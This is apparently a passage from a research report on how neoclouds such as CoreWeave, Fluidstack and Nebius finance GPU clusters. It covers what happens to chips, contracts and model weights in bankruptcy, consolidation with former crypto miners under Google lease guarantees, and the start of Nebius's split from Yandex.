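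CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, replied that the company would not sell unsecured debt at current yields and did not need to. It planned to rely on customer prepayments, delayed-draw term loans (DDTLs) and operating cash flow. Intrator also cancelled his planned share sales. Another co-founder, Brian Venturo, bought $30 million of CoreWeave's bonds, according to ABC Money's *CoreWeave bond purchase* (2026). His purchase is weak evidence that the company is healthy, because he had earlier sold more than $1.2 billion of its shares.

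CoreWeave's plan is plausible but depends on tenants continuing to pay early. Analysts expected the company to spend about $50 billion a year from 2027. If GPU-backed loans covered 70 to 80 per cent of that, it would need another $10 billion to $15 billion a year. The $9 billion of prepayments and deposits it was expecting would cover most of one year's gap. CoreWeave would need similar sums every year it kept spending at that rate, plus enough cash to repay its existing debts.

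Lenders were still willing to finance chips for a strong tenant. In early December, CoreWeave arranged a six-year loan of about $4.35 billion for GPUs in Dalton, Georgia, that will serve Meta. Orders for the loan exceeded $10 billion, and the margin fell to about 3 percentage points above the benchmark, according to *CoreWeave Anleihe 2031*, a second Aktiencheck article with the same title. That was 0.75 points more than CoreWeave had paid on its Meta-backed loan in March. Nebius also sought $3.5 billion in loans that autumn.

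CoreWeave's unsecured bonds fell to record lows the day after lenders agreed the price of the Meta-backed loan. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about 20 per cent below its internal target for the fourth quarter. Repayment of the loan depends mainly on Meta, while bondholders are exposed to every large tenant, including OpenAI.

### Do lenders oversee AI?

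Lenders influence who gets frontier compute. They offer the cheapest loans for clusters whose tenants have strong credit ratings, so Meta's size and profits make it easier for CoreWeave to build for Meta than for a start-up. The August loan also sets criteria for the customers that can replace the first tenants when their contracts end. Lenders can also favour one site over another, because a missed delivery date can bring forward repayments under the $8.5 billion loan.

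Lenders make these choices because they risk not being repaid. They would therefore prefer a tenant with an excellent credit rating and poor safety practices to a careful but unprofitable lab. The SPV's reports on installation and operations can show whether a cluster exists and works, but they contain little information about the models running on it. The May agreement requires attention to money laundering, corruption and the borrower's ownership, but identifying who owns CoreWeave's subsidiary is different from checking who ultimately uses its chips.

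Lenders could be a useful source of information. They know the names of tenants that CoreWeave blacks out in public filings, and they receive regular reports on equipment that outsiders can only estimate. They have also shown that a private contract can control a cluster's cash and require approval for major changes. A government with the legal power to request similar information could obtain it without creating a new reporting system.

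The lenders' financial interests could also work against a safety intervention. If CoreWeave suspended a tenant over a dangerous training run, the tenant might claim a breach of contract. A serious enough breach could trigger the cash trap and cut CoreWeave off from the SPV's surplus, even if the suspension was justified. Lenders would be more likely to accept such suspensions if the tenant's contract clearly allowed them and required the tenant to keep paying.

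## What happens to the chips and contracts when a neocloud fails?

If a US neocloud fails, its clusters will probably keep running for a while, because a cluster with a paying tenant is usually worth more to lenders than its chips alone. But a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) often owns the GPUs and holds the tenant's contract, while its parent employs the engineers who run the cluster. US bankruptcy law can protect the parent from its creditors without protecting the SPV from its lenders.

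### From default to Chapter 11

A default can start with a missed payment or a broken covenant. The loan agreement that CoreWeave's SPV signed in May 2026 allows the owner to repair certain breaches by putting in new money, called "cure equity". If the lenders demand early repayment in the loan's second year, the SPV also owes them a 2 per cent premium.

Lenders can then seize and sell the SPV's chips under the Uniform Commercial Code, the state law that governs secured loans. They don't need a court judgment if they can seize the chips peacefully, but the sale must be commercially reasonable. Lenders could instead take over the SPV through its shares, which would disrupt the tenant least because the tenant's contract would still be with the same company.

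The lenders have to act together. Under the May agreement, their agent needn't use its discretionary powers until the required majority of lenders instructs it in writing, and the agent has almost no duty to maintain the equipment. CoreWeave can also bar competitors it names from becoming lenders. This excludes some of the companies best able to run a seized cluster, although the lenders could still hire one of them to run it.

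A lender can cripple a company without touching its equipment. The software developer Builder.ai entered insolvency proceedings in 2025 after its lender seized most of its cash, according to Internet Policy Review's *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?*

The parent may respond by filing for Chapter 11, a court-supervised process in which the existing managers normally stay in charge while the company restructures its debts. The filing triggers an automatic stay, which bars creditors from collecting debts from the company or seizing its property. Creditors can ask the court to lift the stay.

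The stay doesn't provide money to keep operating. A company in Chapter 11 needs consent or court approval to spend cash that its lenders have a claim on, so it often takes out a new loan. When the data-centre operator Cyxtera filed in June 2023, some of its lenders committed to lend it up to $200 million, and Cyxtera said its platform ran without interruption. CoreWeave would need far more. Subtracting its adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation from its revenue gives running costs of about $1.4 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $15 million a day. At that rate, $200 million would last 13 days without tenants' payments, which would cover much of the cost.

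### Keeping, transferring or rejecting contracts

A company in Chapter 11 can choose which unfinished contracts to keep. If it keeps one, it must pay any arrears and show that it can meet its future obligations. It can usually transfer a contract to a buyer even if the contract forbids this. If it rejects a contract, that counts as a breach, and the other party can claim damages.

| Debtor's choice | Landlord | Tenant of the cluster |
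|---|---|---|
| Keep | Receives arrears and future rent | Keeps its capacity and must keep paying |
| Transfer | Gets a new occupier | Gets a new operator |
| Reject | Recovers the building and has a limited claim for lost rent | Loses its capacity and has a claim for damages, usually unsecured |

The company has 120 days to decide whether to keep a building lease, and the court can add 90 more. It must normally pay rent in the meantime. It usually has longer to decide whether to keep a customer contract, which can leave the customer uncertain for months. The customer generally can't leave just because the company filed for bankruptcy, since Chapter 11 overrides most clauses that allow this.

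Some neoclouds sign 15-year leases while their customers commit for anything from a few hours to several years, according to CRE Daily's *Neocloud Tenants Spark Data Center Financing Concerns*. If a neocloud rejects a lease with 12 years left, the law caps the landlord's claim for future rent at roughly 15 per cent of the remaining term, or 1.8 years' rent, though courts differ on the calculation. The landlord may still do well if powered buildings are scarce and it can find another tenant quickly.

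A company can also sell its assets free of most existing claims, with the court's approval. Such a sale can take only 30 to 90 days, according to Compute Law Blog's *Distressed AI data centers and bankruptcy*, an anonymous legal guide from May 2026. A buyer could take over the machines, the building lease and the staff together.

### If the SPV stays out of bankruptcy

The parent's automatic stay generally doesn't cover chips that belong to the SPV, so the SPV's lenders can seize them while the parent is in Chapter 11. Whether they can also seize the SPV's shares depends on which company pledged them. CoreWeave pledged the shares in its *Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2023), so its own bankruptcy would block the seizure. For a later loan, a separate holding company pledged the shares, and CoreWeave was only the guarantor. If that holding company, like the SPV, stayed out of bankruptcy,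 the lenders could take the shares, but they would have to wait to collect on CoreWeave's guarantee.

An SPV outside bankruptcy would also lack some of the protection that Chapter 11 gives a debtor. If the tenant's contract allowed termination on the operator's insolvency, the tenant could probably use that clause against the SPV. The parent could also reject its agreement to run the SPV's cluster. The lenders would then control the chips but have nobody to operate them, and the parent's engineers would have no chips to run, so both sides would have good reason to agree a price for continued service.

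The separation might not survive the parent's bankruptcy. In 2009 the shopping-centre company General Growth Properties put many of its SPVs into Chapter 11 along with itself, and the court refused to dismiss the SPVs' cases. Courts can also pool the assets and debts of related companies, though they rarely do. Compute Law Blog reported that no court had yet decided whether an AI data-centre SPV's assets are separate from its parent's.

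British and Dutch law give outsiders more control. In a British administration, an insolvency practitioner replaces the directors and a moratorium temporarily stops creditors from enforcing their claims, but the practitioner has no general power to transfer contracts without the other party's consent. In a Dutch bankruptcy, a trustee takes over from management, and secured lenders can usually enforce their claims as if there were no bankruptcy, although a judge can make them wait for up to four months. These rules matter for Nscale, which is based in Britain, and Nebius, whose parent is Dutch.

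### What lenders would recover

The illustrative neocloud from the discussion of GPU-backed debt borrowed $850 million at 6 per cent over five years. After two yearly payments of $202 million, it still owes about $539 million. If the lenders sell the chips for $400 million, they recover 74 per cent:

$400 million ÷ $539 million = 74%

The tenant's contract has three years left and brings in $280 million a year after running costs. At a discount rate of 6 per cent, that income is worth about $748 million today:

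$280 million ÷ 1.06 + $280 million ÷ 1.06² + $280 million ÷ 1.06³ = $748 million

The contract is therefore worth $209 million more than the debt. Any surplus goes to the SPV's owner, so the parent's other creditors also benefit if the cluster keeps running. The table shows how the result changes if the lenders lose the tenant or the service stops. It excludes any resale value the chips might have after the three years, which would make running the cluster more attractive.

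| Outcome | Value today | Share of debt covered |
|---|---|---|
| Sell the chips now | $400 million | 74% |
| Original tenant stays for three years | $748 million | All |
| New tenant pays 25% less | $481 million | 89% |
| New tenant pays 50% less | $214 million | 40% |
| Original tenant returns after a year without service | $371 million | 69% |

Lenders would do better to keep running the cluster unless rent fell by more than about a third. A long stoppage could also change their decision. The last row assumes that the tenant pays nothing for a year while running costs continue in full. Switching off the machines to save electricity would reduce the loss somewhat.

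Lenders may also sell the chips if they lose the building, if the tenant itself fails, or if the contracts are short, like those behind CoreWeave's August 2026 loan. If CoreWeave failed after those contracts ended, the lenders would have only the chips and any new customers they could find.

The $400 million is an assumption, and a wave of failures could push the actual price much lower. The average spot rent for an H100 fell about 57 per cent between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited in *Are the Neoclouds Done?* (Feeley, 2026). Feeley expects most of the value in a restructuring to come from sites with power and grid connections. If he is right, landlords could be in a stronger position than GPU lenders, because many neoclouds only rent their sites.

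### The staff who run the cluster

A cluster quickly loses value without people to maintain it. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) puts the failure rate of data-centre GPUs at about 9 per cent a year. At that rate, a cluster of 25,000 GPUs would have about six failures a day. A lender also can't seize the engineers' knowledge of how the network was set up and which machines cause trouble.

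A company in Chapter 11 normally immediately asks the court for permission to keep paying wages. If lenders take over only the SPV, the engineers remain employees of the parent. The lenders would need to hire them, pay the parent for their services or bring in another operator, which would need time to learn the system.

Some loan contracts give lenders a right to step in. McNulty reports that if the AI developer xAI defaults on a $5 billion debt facility from June 2025, the lenders can take over its Colossus cluster and rent it to other AI companies until they recover their money. She doubts that the investment firms involved would want to do this. The right has little practical value unless the lenders have already found someone who can run the site.

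### Who holds a tenant's data and model weights?

The operator normally keeps physical control of a tenant's data during a bankruptcy but does not become its owner. That data may include model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. They may be on drives in the SPV's servers or in the parent's storage. The lenders' claim covers the SPV's equipment but not the tenant's weights stored on it.

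A tenant can copy its model weights quickly if it still has access. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes, which CoreWeave's fastest direct connection, at 400 gigabits per second, could in theory transfer in 40 seconds. Ten petabytes of training data would take more than two days. A tenant that keeps copies elsewhere is more likely to lose computing capacity than its model.

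A tenant can still lose access. According to Internet Policy Review, moving a service may require encryption keys, licences, staff and replacement capacity as well as data. A contractual right to retrieve files won't help much if the operator has stopped paying its network provider, and the tenant may not be able to read them if the operator holds the only copy of the keys.

The EU Data Act requires cloud providers to help customers switch providers. Their contracts must give customers at least 30 days after the switching period to retrieve their data, and must guarantee its erasure afterwards. Outside the EU, tenants depend more on their contracts, and public copies of large contracts may omit these terms. A careful tenant would ask for continued access during a payment dispute, its own encryption keys, and proof of erasure before any drive leaves the site.

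An operator's contractual promise to delete data is least reliable when the operator has run out of money. If the operator rejects the contract in bankruptcy, the tenant still owns its model weights but may only be able to claim damages for the failure to erase them. Encrypting the weights with keys that only the tenant holds protects them better, because a buyer of the used servers couldn't read the files.

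### What happened to Core Scientific's customers

Core Scientific, now one of CoreWeave's landlords, ran data centres for bitcoin miners when it filed for Chapter 11 in December 2022, after the price of bitcoin fell sharply. It kept operating and left bankruptcy in January 2024.

Core Scientific's customers fared less well. NFN8, a mining company, had started using Core Scientific's sites in 2020 and relied on them for most of its operations by the end of 2022. Core Scientific kept serving some miners, but its contract with NFN8 ended in mid-2023, according to ServerNews. NFN8 then had thousands of working machines that it couldn't immediately install elsewhere. It hoped to have them running at new sites by spring 2024, but that April the bitcoin network halved the reward for mining.

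Some investors who owned machines and leased them to NFN8 also lost income. NFN8 kept paying those whose machines were running at other companies' sites. It suspended payments to owners of stranded machines unless they objected, according to a filing quoted in *Cryptominer NFN8 Files for Bankruptcy after Data Center Fire and Bitcoin Slump* (Oladimeji, 2026).

NFN8 filed for Chapter 11 on 2 February 2026. Wang (2026), in *NFN8 Group files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy*, reports that a fire at its site in Crystal City, Texas, had cut its capacity and revenue by about half. NFN8 owed payments to more than 250 equipment owners and borrowed $2.75 million to keep operating while it tried to sell all its assets, according to Chapter11Cases' *Bitcoin Mining Company NFN8 Group Files Chapter 11 After Fire*. Core Scientific's bankruptcy probably contributed to NFN8's failure, but low mining income and the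 fire came later and may have mattered more.

Bitcoin machines are much easier to relocate than GPU clusters. Each can work alone wherever electricity is cheap, whereas the GPUs in a cluster need a fast network and often liquid cooling. Even so, NFN8 expected to need most of a year to restart its stranded bitcoin machines. A buyer could, however, rent GPUs to many kinds of customer, while a bitcoin machine can do little except mine.

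The two kinds of customer also face different losses. NFN8's machines were at Core Scientific's sites, so it needed somewhere else to put them. A neocloud's tenant doesn't own the chips and needs another cluster, which may be impossible to find quickly during a shortage. The tenant may also have private data on the failed operator's machines, a problem bitcoin miners barely have.

### Have any neoclouds failed?

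The clearest reported case is Genesis Cloud, a small GPU cloud company in Munich that had raised $6.6 million and had about 24 employees. According to Bizety's *The Fall of Neocloud Provider Genesis Cloud*, the company's website added "i.L.", the German abbreviation for "in liquidation", to its name. Solvent German companies can also go into liquidation, so this doesn't prove that Genesis Cloud was insolvent. Bizety suggests that falling GPU rental prices and costly new chips contributed to the liquidation, but offers little evidence of the cause or of what happened to customers.

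As of May 2026, no major specialist AI data-centre operator was known to have filed for Chapter 11, according to Compute Law Blog. By late November, the Australian neocloud Firmus was in serious difficulty. Its planned stock-market listing had collapsed, and it owed $1.2 billion to lenders led by Blackstone, according to Head Topics' *Firmus faces $450,000 daily debt as Nvidia return offers possible rescue*. Firmus had signed contracts worth $19.4 billion but needed much more money to build the data centres for them. Its founders had pledged all their shares to the lenders.

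Some forecasts are much bleaker than the record so far. The research firm Gartner has projected that 80 per cent of independent neoclouds will have to shut down by the end of the decade, according to The Daily Upside's *Another Neocloud Meltdown Means Little to Big Tech’s Big Plans*. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX competes with neoclouds, warned in October 2026 that more than 200 could run into severe difficulty, according to Hindustan Times' *Neocloud stocks fall*. Many weak firms may sell themselves to stronger ones before they file for bankruptcy.

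The failure of UKCloud, a British cloud provider used by public bodies, shows how a provider can shut down in an orderly way. After a court ordered its liquidation in October 2022, the government provided £20 million to keep its services running while customers moved. All of them had left by February 2023, reportedly without unexpected disruption to public services. A neocloud's customers would find it harder to leave if no other company had enough GPUs for them.

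### Reselling seized chips

US export controls apply to advanced GPUs no matter who owns them. A lender that seizes chips in Texas can generally sell them to another US operator without an export licence. If the buyer wants to ship them abroad, the sale may need a licence, depending on the chip, the destination and the buyer. US rules can also cover the resale of American chips that are already in another country.

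A bankruptcy court can remove lenders' claims from the chips but can't waive export law. A new owner needs approval from the Commerce Department to take over the failed company's export licence. Lenders also face some risk, because the rules forbid them to sell or finance chips if they know that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. A lender in a hurry may prefer to sell the whole cluster to one known operator, because selling the chips in small lots would mean checking many more buyers.

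US law doesn't appear to contain a general duty to tell an AI or security authority when a large cluster changes hands. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for companies to report large clusters they acquired, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The government would still learn of some transfers, because Chapter 11 sales take place in open court, competition authorities review large acquisitions, and some foreign buyers must notify the committee that screens foreign investment for security risks.

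A lender that takes over an SPV outside bankruptcy could avoid most of these checks. US competition rules generally exempt creditors that acquire collateral after a default, and no export takes place if the chips stay where they are. A listed parent might have to tell its investors, but a private neocloud could lose control of a large cluster without any public announcement.

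## Are neoclouds and former crypto miners merging into fewer owners?

Many companies still own the sites that neoclouds use, and CoreWeave's largest attempted takeover failed. Control is more concentrated than ownership, because a few operators hold long leases on land that former crypto miners own. Google guarantees much of the rent at several of these sites.

### What the miners bring

Bitcoin miners run computers that compete for newly issued coins, and they need large amounts of cheap electricity. They have spent years acquiring land, substations and grid connections. AI companies now want these sites because a new grid connection of the same size can take years to obtain.

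A miner can convert its site and lease it to a neocloud, as Core Scientific, Hut 8, TeraWulf and Cipher Mining have done. It can also buy GPUs and sell computing directly, as IREN does to Microsoft.

| Miner | Landlord | Chip owner | Operator | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core Scientific | Core Scientific | CoreWeave or its subsidiaries | CoreWeave | CoreWeave's customers |
| Hut 8, at River Bend | Hut 8 | Not disclosed | Fluidstack | Anthropic |
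| IREN | IREN | IREN | IREN | Microsoft |

Landlords earn much less per megawatt than companies that sell computing. Hut 8's lease at its River Bend campus in Louisiana is worth $7.0 billion over 15 years for 245 MW:

$7.0 billion ÷ 15 years ÷ 245 MW = about $1.9 million per MW a year

CoreWeave's figure for the third quarter of 2026 was $9.2 million, nearly five times as much, although the two companies may not measure power in the same way. But CoreWeave has to buy chips that may lose value quickly. A miner that follows IREN takes on that risk in return for higher revenue.

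### CoreWeave's bid for Core Scientific

In July 2025 CoreWeave agreed to buy Core Scientific, one of its main landlords, which had left bankruptcy 18 months earlier. SiliconANGLE's *Core Scientific shareholders dismiss $9B CoreWeave deal over valuation worries* (2025) put the price at about $9 billion, all in CoreWeave shares. The purchase would have made CoreWeave the owner as well as the operator of the sites it rented from Core Scientific.

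Core Scientific's shareholders were to receive 0.1235 CoreWeave shares for each of their own, which would have given them less than 10 per cent of the combined company, as Oladimeji (2025), in *Core Scientific Shareholders Vote Against Acquisition by CoreWeave*, reports. Because the ratio was fixed, the value of the offer moved with CoreWeave's share price. Share prices in Bloomberg Law's *Core Scientific Investors Spurn CoreWeave Takeover in Vote* (2025) imply that CoreWeave stood at about $140 before the vote and Core Scientific at about $20.77:

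$140 × 0.1235 = $17.29 per Core Scientific share

Shareholders would have received about 17 per cent less than the market price. Firms that advise investors on how to vote had also said that the bid undervalued the company.

CoreWeave's bid for Core Scientific failed on 30 October 2025. Core Scientific (2025) announced that the deal had not received enough votes and that it had ended the agreement immediately and would stay on Nasdaq. CoreWeave (2025) confirmed this and said the two companies would continue to work together. Some trade websites still wrongly describe the purchase as completed.

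CoreWeave kept its leases, so the vote did not change who ran the clusters.

### Google's lease guarantees

A miner usually has to borrow to convert its site, and lenders may doubt that a young company such as Fluidstack can pay rent for ten years or more. Google makes the loan safer by promising to step in if Fluidstack fails to pay.

TeraWulf's *Form 8-K* (2025) describes one of the first of these deals. In August 2025 TeraWulf's subsidiary Akela agreed to lease more than 200 MW at Lake Mariner, in upstate New York, to Fluidstack for ten years. The guarantee covers missed payments and insolvency, and TeraWulf's *Form of Recognition Agreement* (2025) sets out what happens next:

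1. Akela notifies Google, which has 30 days to check the facts.
2. Google can pay the overdue rent and take over the lease, or it can let the lease end and pay Akela a termination fee.
3. Google must take over the lease if the default comes in the first six years and the installed equipment can use at least half of the planned power.
4. If Google pays the fee instead, it receives a share of Akela equal to the fee divided by the cost of developing the site. A $500 million fee on a $2 billion site would give it 25 per cent.

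If Fluidstack has missed a payment but isn't insolvent, Google can also pay the rent and leave Fluidstack in place while Akela tries to recover the money.

The agreement also gives large customers some protection. If Google takes over, it must offer up to 12 months' access to any customer that has equipment in the building and a contract with Fluidstack for at least 200 MW. A lab in that position could keep its machines running, but it would have to agree terms with Google, which develops competing models.

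The guarantee takes effect only when the lease begins, and a tenant that cancels because of long delays would not trigger it, according to the copy of TeraWulf's risk factors in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. Lenders therefore still bear the construction risk.

In return, Google often receives a stake in the landlord. The table combines figures from Fortune (2025), Hut 8 (2025) and Paul, Weiss, a law firm that advised TeraWulf.

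| Site | Landlord | Google's guarantee | Google's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, New York | TeraWulf | $3.2 billion | Warrants for about 14% of TeraWulf |
| Abernathy, Texas | Joint venture of TeraWulf and Fluidstack | $1.3 billion | Not stated |
| Cipher's site in Texas | Cipher Mining | $1.4 billion | 5.4% of Cipher |
| River Bend, Louisiana | Hut 8 | Lease payments for 15 years, about $7 billion | None announced |

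Google's first warrants on TeraWulf were in effect a payment for the guarantee. They gave Google the right to buy 41 million shares at a set price of one cent each, or about $410,000 in total.

Google probably wants chip sales more than these stakes. The Next Web's *Google has promised to pay $44bn of rent* explains that cheaper debt helps developers build sites that use Google's AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), which Anthropic then rents. Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's campus in Ohio has a similar purpose.

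Google's guarantees had reached as much as $44 billion by July 2026, up from about $6.5 billion the previous September. According to a report in The Information that Shah (2026) summarises, they covered roughly 2.4 GW at about ten sites, and none was yet in force because no site was finished. The four guarantees in the table add up to about $13 billion. Google has also begun to support labs directly. It agreed to guarantee four of Anthropic's own leases in Texas and expected to receive about 20 per cent of that project, according to Quartz (2026).

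### From landlord to lab at River Bend

At the River Bend campus, separate companies supply the power, build the data centre, operate the cluster and use it. The utility Entergy Louisiana supplies 330 MW. Hut 8 is building the data centre and expects JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs to arrange loans for up to 85 per cent of the cost. Hut 8 leases 245 MW of computing capacity to Fluidstack, which pays the rent and most of the property's running costs. Fluidstack will operate the cluster, and Hut 8 (2025) names Anthropic as the user. The first data hall is due in the second quarter of 2027.

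Hut 8 also expects to sign a contract to help run the building, with a second guarantee from Google. Under that contract, the landlord's staff would look after power and cooling, and Fluidstack's staff would look after the machines.

Hut 8 has not said who will own the chips. According to press reports quoted by Lockwood, Anthropic is installing Google's TPUs at sites it is developing with Fluidstack, but the chips could belong to Anthropic, Fluidstack, Google or a finance company. The Lake Mariner agreement provides for equipment that belongs to Google or to Fluidstack's customers, so Fluidstack may own few of the chips in the buildings it leases.

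If Fluidstack failed, Hut 8 would still own the building and could claim rent from Google. Anthropic would still need a new operator.

### Mergers and long leases

The best-documented deals of 2025 and 2026 did not combine two large neoclouds.

| Deal | Outcome | Effect on ownership |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave and Core Scientific | Failed, October 2025 | None |
| CoreWeave and Weights & Biases | Completed, 2025 | Added software for tracking AI training, but no data centres |
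| TeraWulf and Fluidstack, at Abernathy | Joint venture signed, October 2025 | Shared ownership of one campus |
| SpaceX and xAI | Completed, 2026 | Brought xAI's Colossus clusters into SpaceX |

According to ABI Research, neoclouds have mainly bought software, data and AI start-ups so that they can sell more than raw computing. These purchases may help a neocloud keep its customers, but they do not reduce the number of companies that own clusters.

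Long leases have concentrated control much more. Fluidstack has leased or is jointly developing 380 MW at Lake Mariner, 168 MW at Abernathy and 245 MW at River Bend, a total of 793 MW, in addition to its capacity at Cipher's site. The landlords are Hut 8, Cipher, TeraWulf and a joint venture, but Fluidstack is the only operator.

A lease gives less lasting control than a purchase, because the operator can lose the site if it stops paying or when the term ends. While the lease lasts, though, the operator decides who uses the cluster, even if its landlord merges with another.

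### SpaceX as a rival owner

SpaceX now rents out AI clusters as well as using them for its own models. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1 in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 MW of capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Anthropic later added capacity at Colossus 2. Both companies' stock-market filings confirm the arrangement.

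SpaceX's filing put the rent at $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a discount for the first two months, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. Anthropic's later filing gave a maximum of $84.5 billion, almost twice the total of those payments, according to a Reuters report relayed in 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). The higher figure probably includes additional capacity.

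Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. Three months' rent at the original rate is $3.75 billion, less than 5 per cent of the contract's maximum value. A neocloud would struggle to borrow against such a contract, but SpaceX has other revenue. Anthropic could also lose a very large cluster within three months if SpaceX, a competitor, decided to take it back.

SpaceX may have rented out Colossus 1 because the site didn't suit its needs. Bloomberg reported that SpaceX had trouble connecting the site's mixture of chips to its other data centres (cited in Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). But SpaceX has since found a second tenant, the AI developer Reflection AI, which will pay $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). SpaceX therefore looks like a lasting competitor to the neoclouds.

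### How many neoclouds will survive?

In October 2026, Gartner forecast that more than 80 per cent of neoclouds would "cease independent operations" by 2030. The phrase includes firms that merge or sell themselves, although some reports implied that all of them would shut down. Gartner analyst John Lovelock spoke of consolidation, mergers and acquisitions, according to Asianet Newsable's *Gartner Warns $3.5 Trillion AI Investments In Jeopardy*.

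Gartner calculates that owners of AI data centres need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their spending, financing costs and a 12 per cent return. It expects them to earn at most $3.6 trillion, or 42 per cent of that, according to IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026). Gartner argues that hyperscalers can cover the shortfall with income from other businesses, while neoclouds cannot.

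The gap alone doesn't establish the 80 per cent figure, because the gap is for the whole industry and a company can survive for years on a return below 12 per cent. Lovelock also said that the industry already had more computing capacity than demand, which is hard to reconcile with CoreWeave's price increases that summer. He could still be right about 2030, when much more capacity will be running.

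Gartner (2026) had also forecast in June that neoclouds would take 20 per cent of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030. That share would be about $53 billion a year, more than three times CoreWeave's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The two forecasts are compatible if a few large neoclouds grow while most of the others disappear.

Mint's *Elon Musk says more than 200 neoclouds face ‘guppy-level death’* cites a report by The Information that industry executives expected only seven to ten of hundreds of neoclouds to survive. If ten out of 200 survived, 95 per cent would disappear. That percentage depends heavily on which companies count as neoclouds, and Mint also cites a count of only about 30 in the United States.

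Many of the people making or repeating these forecasts have something to gain. Customers' worries about smaller rivals help executives who expect their own companies to survive. Musk repeated the warning while planning to expand his own data centres to 10 GW by late 2027. Gartner sells advice to companies choosing technology suppliers, so it has a reason to publish striking predictions but no obvious stake in which neoclouds fail.

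Bank data suggest a lower risk of outright default. The data company Credit Benchmark puts it at 4.8 per cent a year for neoclouds, according to Kulp, in *What happens if your neocloud fails?* If that rate stayed the same for four years, about 18 per cent would default:

1 − 0.952⁴ = 0.18

The banks' estimates probably leave out many of the weakest firms, which cannot get bank loans. The rate could also rise sharply in a downturn. Even so, takeovers would probably have to account for much of the decline that Gartner expects. The first generation of cloud start-ups is a precedent. Nearly all of them sold themselves, lost importance or retreated into niches as the hyperscalers grew, according to McKinsey's *The evolution of neoclouds and their next moves*.

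### Would fewer owners be easier to oversee?

A regulator could inspect ten neoclouds much more thoroughly than 200. Larger companies are also more likely to have security staff and to publish accounts. But the gain for frontier AI would be modest because a few companies already run most of the largest rented clusters. Consolidation would help more with the many small sellers, which are harder to trace.

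Consolidation would make each failure matter more. Losing one of 200 equally sized neoclouds would remove 0.5 per cent of their combined capacity, while losing one of ten would remove 10 per cent. Larger firms might fail less often, but their customers would have fewer alternatives. Greg Clark of the technology company GDT told Kulp that customers already can't assume they will find replacement capacity.

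A regulator could also be more reluctant to act against a large operator. Suspending a small operator over poor security would affect few customers, whereas suspending one that serves several frontier labs could interrupt services for millions of people.

Oversight becomes easier only if the regulator looks at the companies that control the clusters. Merging Hut 8 and TeraWulf would leave one fewer landlord to register, but Fluidstack would still operate the clusters at both companies' sites. Google's guarantees also connect the two companies. If Anthropic stopped paying Fluidstack, several landlords could call on Google at once, and Google might have to take over leases in three states.

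## How did Nebius separate from Yandex, and how can a neocloud's ownership be checked?

Nebius is the former parent company of Yandex, the Russian internet group. It sold its Russian businesses in 2024 and built a neocloud from what remained. Public documents are good evidence that it no longer owns anything in Russia, and they show who held most of its voting power in 2025. They contain much less about who could influence its staff and software, because no public register records that.

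### From Yandex N.V. to Nebius

The Dutch company Yandex N.V. became the group's parent in 2007 and listed on Nasdaq in May 2011, according to Nebius' *Form 20-F* (2025), its annual report for 2024. Nasdaq halted trading in the shares in February 2022, when Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

In June 2022 the EU sanctioned Arkady Volozh, Yandex's co-founder and chief executive. It argued that Yandex promoted pro-government narratives and was complicit in the war, according to The Kyiv Independent's *EU removes sanctions against Yandex co-founder Volozh*. Volozh resigned as chief executive, and that November Yandex N.V. began the review that led to the sale of its Russian assets. The trade site Online Marketplaces reports in *Yandex Divests Russian Assets for $5.2 Billion* (2024) that the company had to sell them or lose its Nasdaq listing. This is plausible, because trading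 resumed only after the sale.

On 5 February 2024, Yandex N.V. (2024) announced that it would sell its Russian businesses and some international ones for 475 billion roubles, about $5.2 billion. Managers of the Russian business led the buying consortium, which included four financial investors, according to PPC Land's *Yandex N.V. to divest Russia-Based businesses, including its brand*. Reuters (2024) reported that one member was a fund ultimately owned by the oil company Lukoil.

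Russia required foreign owners to sell at a discount of at least 50 per cent. Interfax's *Yandex N.V. selling Yandex to consortium for 475 bln rubles* puts Yandex N.V.'s average market value over the previous three months at 918 billion roubles:

475 ÷ 918 = 52%

The discount on the 918 billion roubles was therefore only 48 per cent. The Moscow Times (2024) describes that figure as the "fair value" to which the rule applied, but the authorities probably used a different valuation.

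The buyers had to pay at least half the price, about $2.6 billion, in cash and the rest in Yandex N.V.'s own shares. Yandex N.V. also had to change its name by 31 July 2024 and could not create services similar to Yandex's for five years, according to *IN BRIEF* from TASS, the Russian state news agency.

Shareholders approved the sale in March 2024. By 28 March the company had the regulatory approvals it needed, according to a later announcement by Yandex N.V. (2024). It completed the sale in two stages, on 17 May and 12 July. Morgan Lewis, the law firm that advised the company, called the deal the largest Western exit from Russia to date (*YNV Announces Completion of the Divestment of its Russia-Based Businesses*, 2024). The company's shares returned to Nasdaq on 21 October under the name Nebius Group.

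The EU lifted its sanctions on Volozh on 12 March 2024, before the sale closed. He had called Russia's invasion "barbaric" in August 2023, according to RFE/RL's *EU Removes Yandex Co-Founder Volozh From Sanctions List*, and his lawyers asked the EU for relief that month, according to The Moscow Times' *EU Lifts Sanctions on Yandex Co-Founder Volozh* (2024). By 21 February 2024, EU governments had agreed to remove him from the list, according to Reuters' *Yandex co-founder Arkady Volozh to be removed from EU Russian sanctions list* (2024). The official notice gave no reasons, according to Interfax's *EU removes former Yandex CEO Volozh from sanctions list*, so his removal doesn't show that the EU had examined Nebius's remaining links to Russia.

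### What Nebius kept and what it cut

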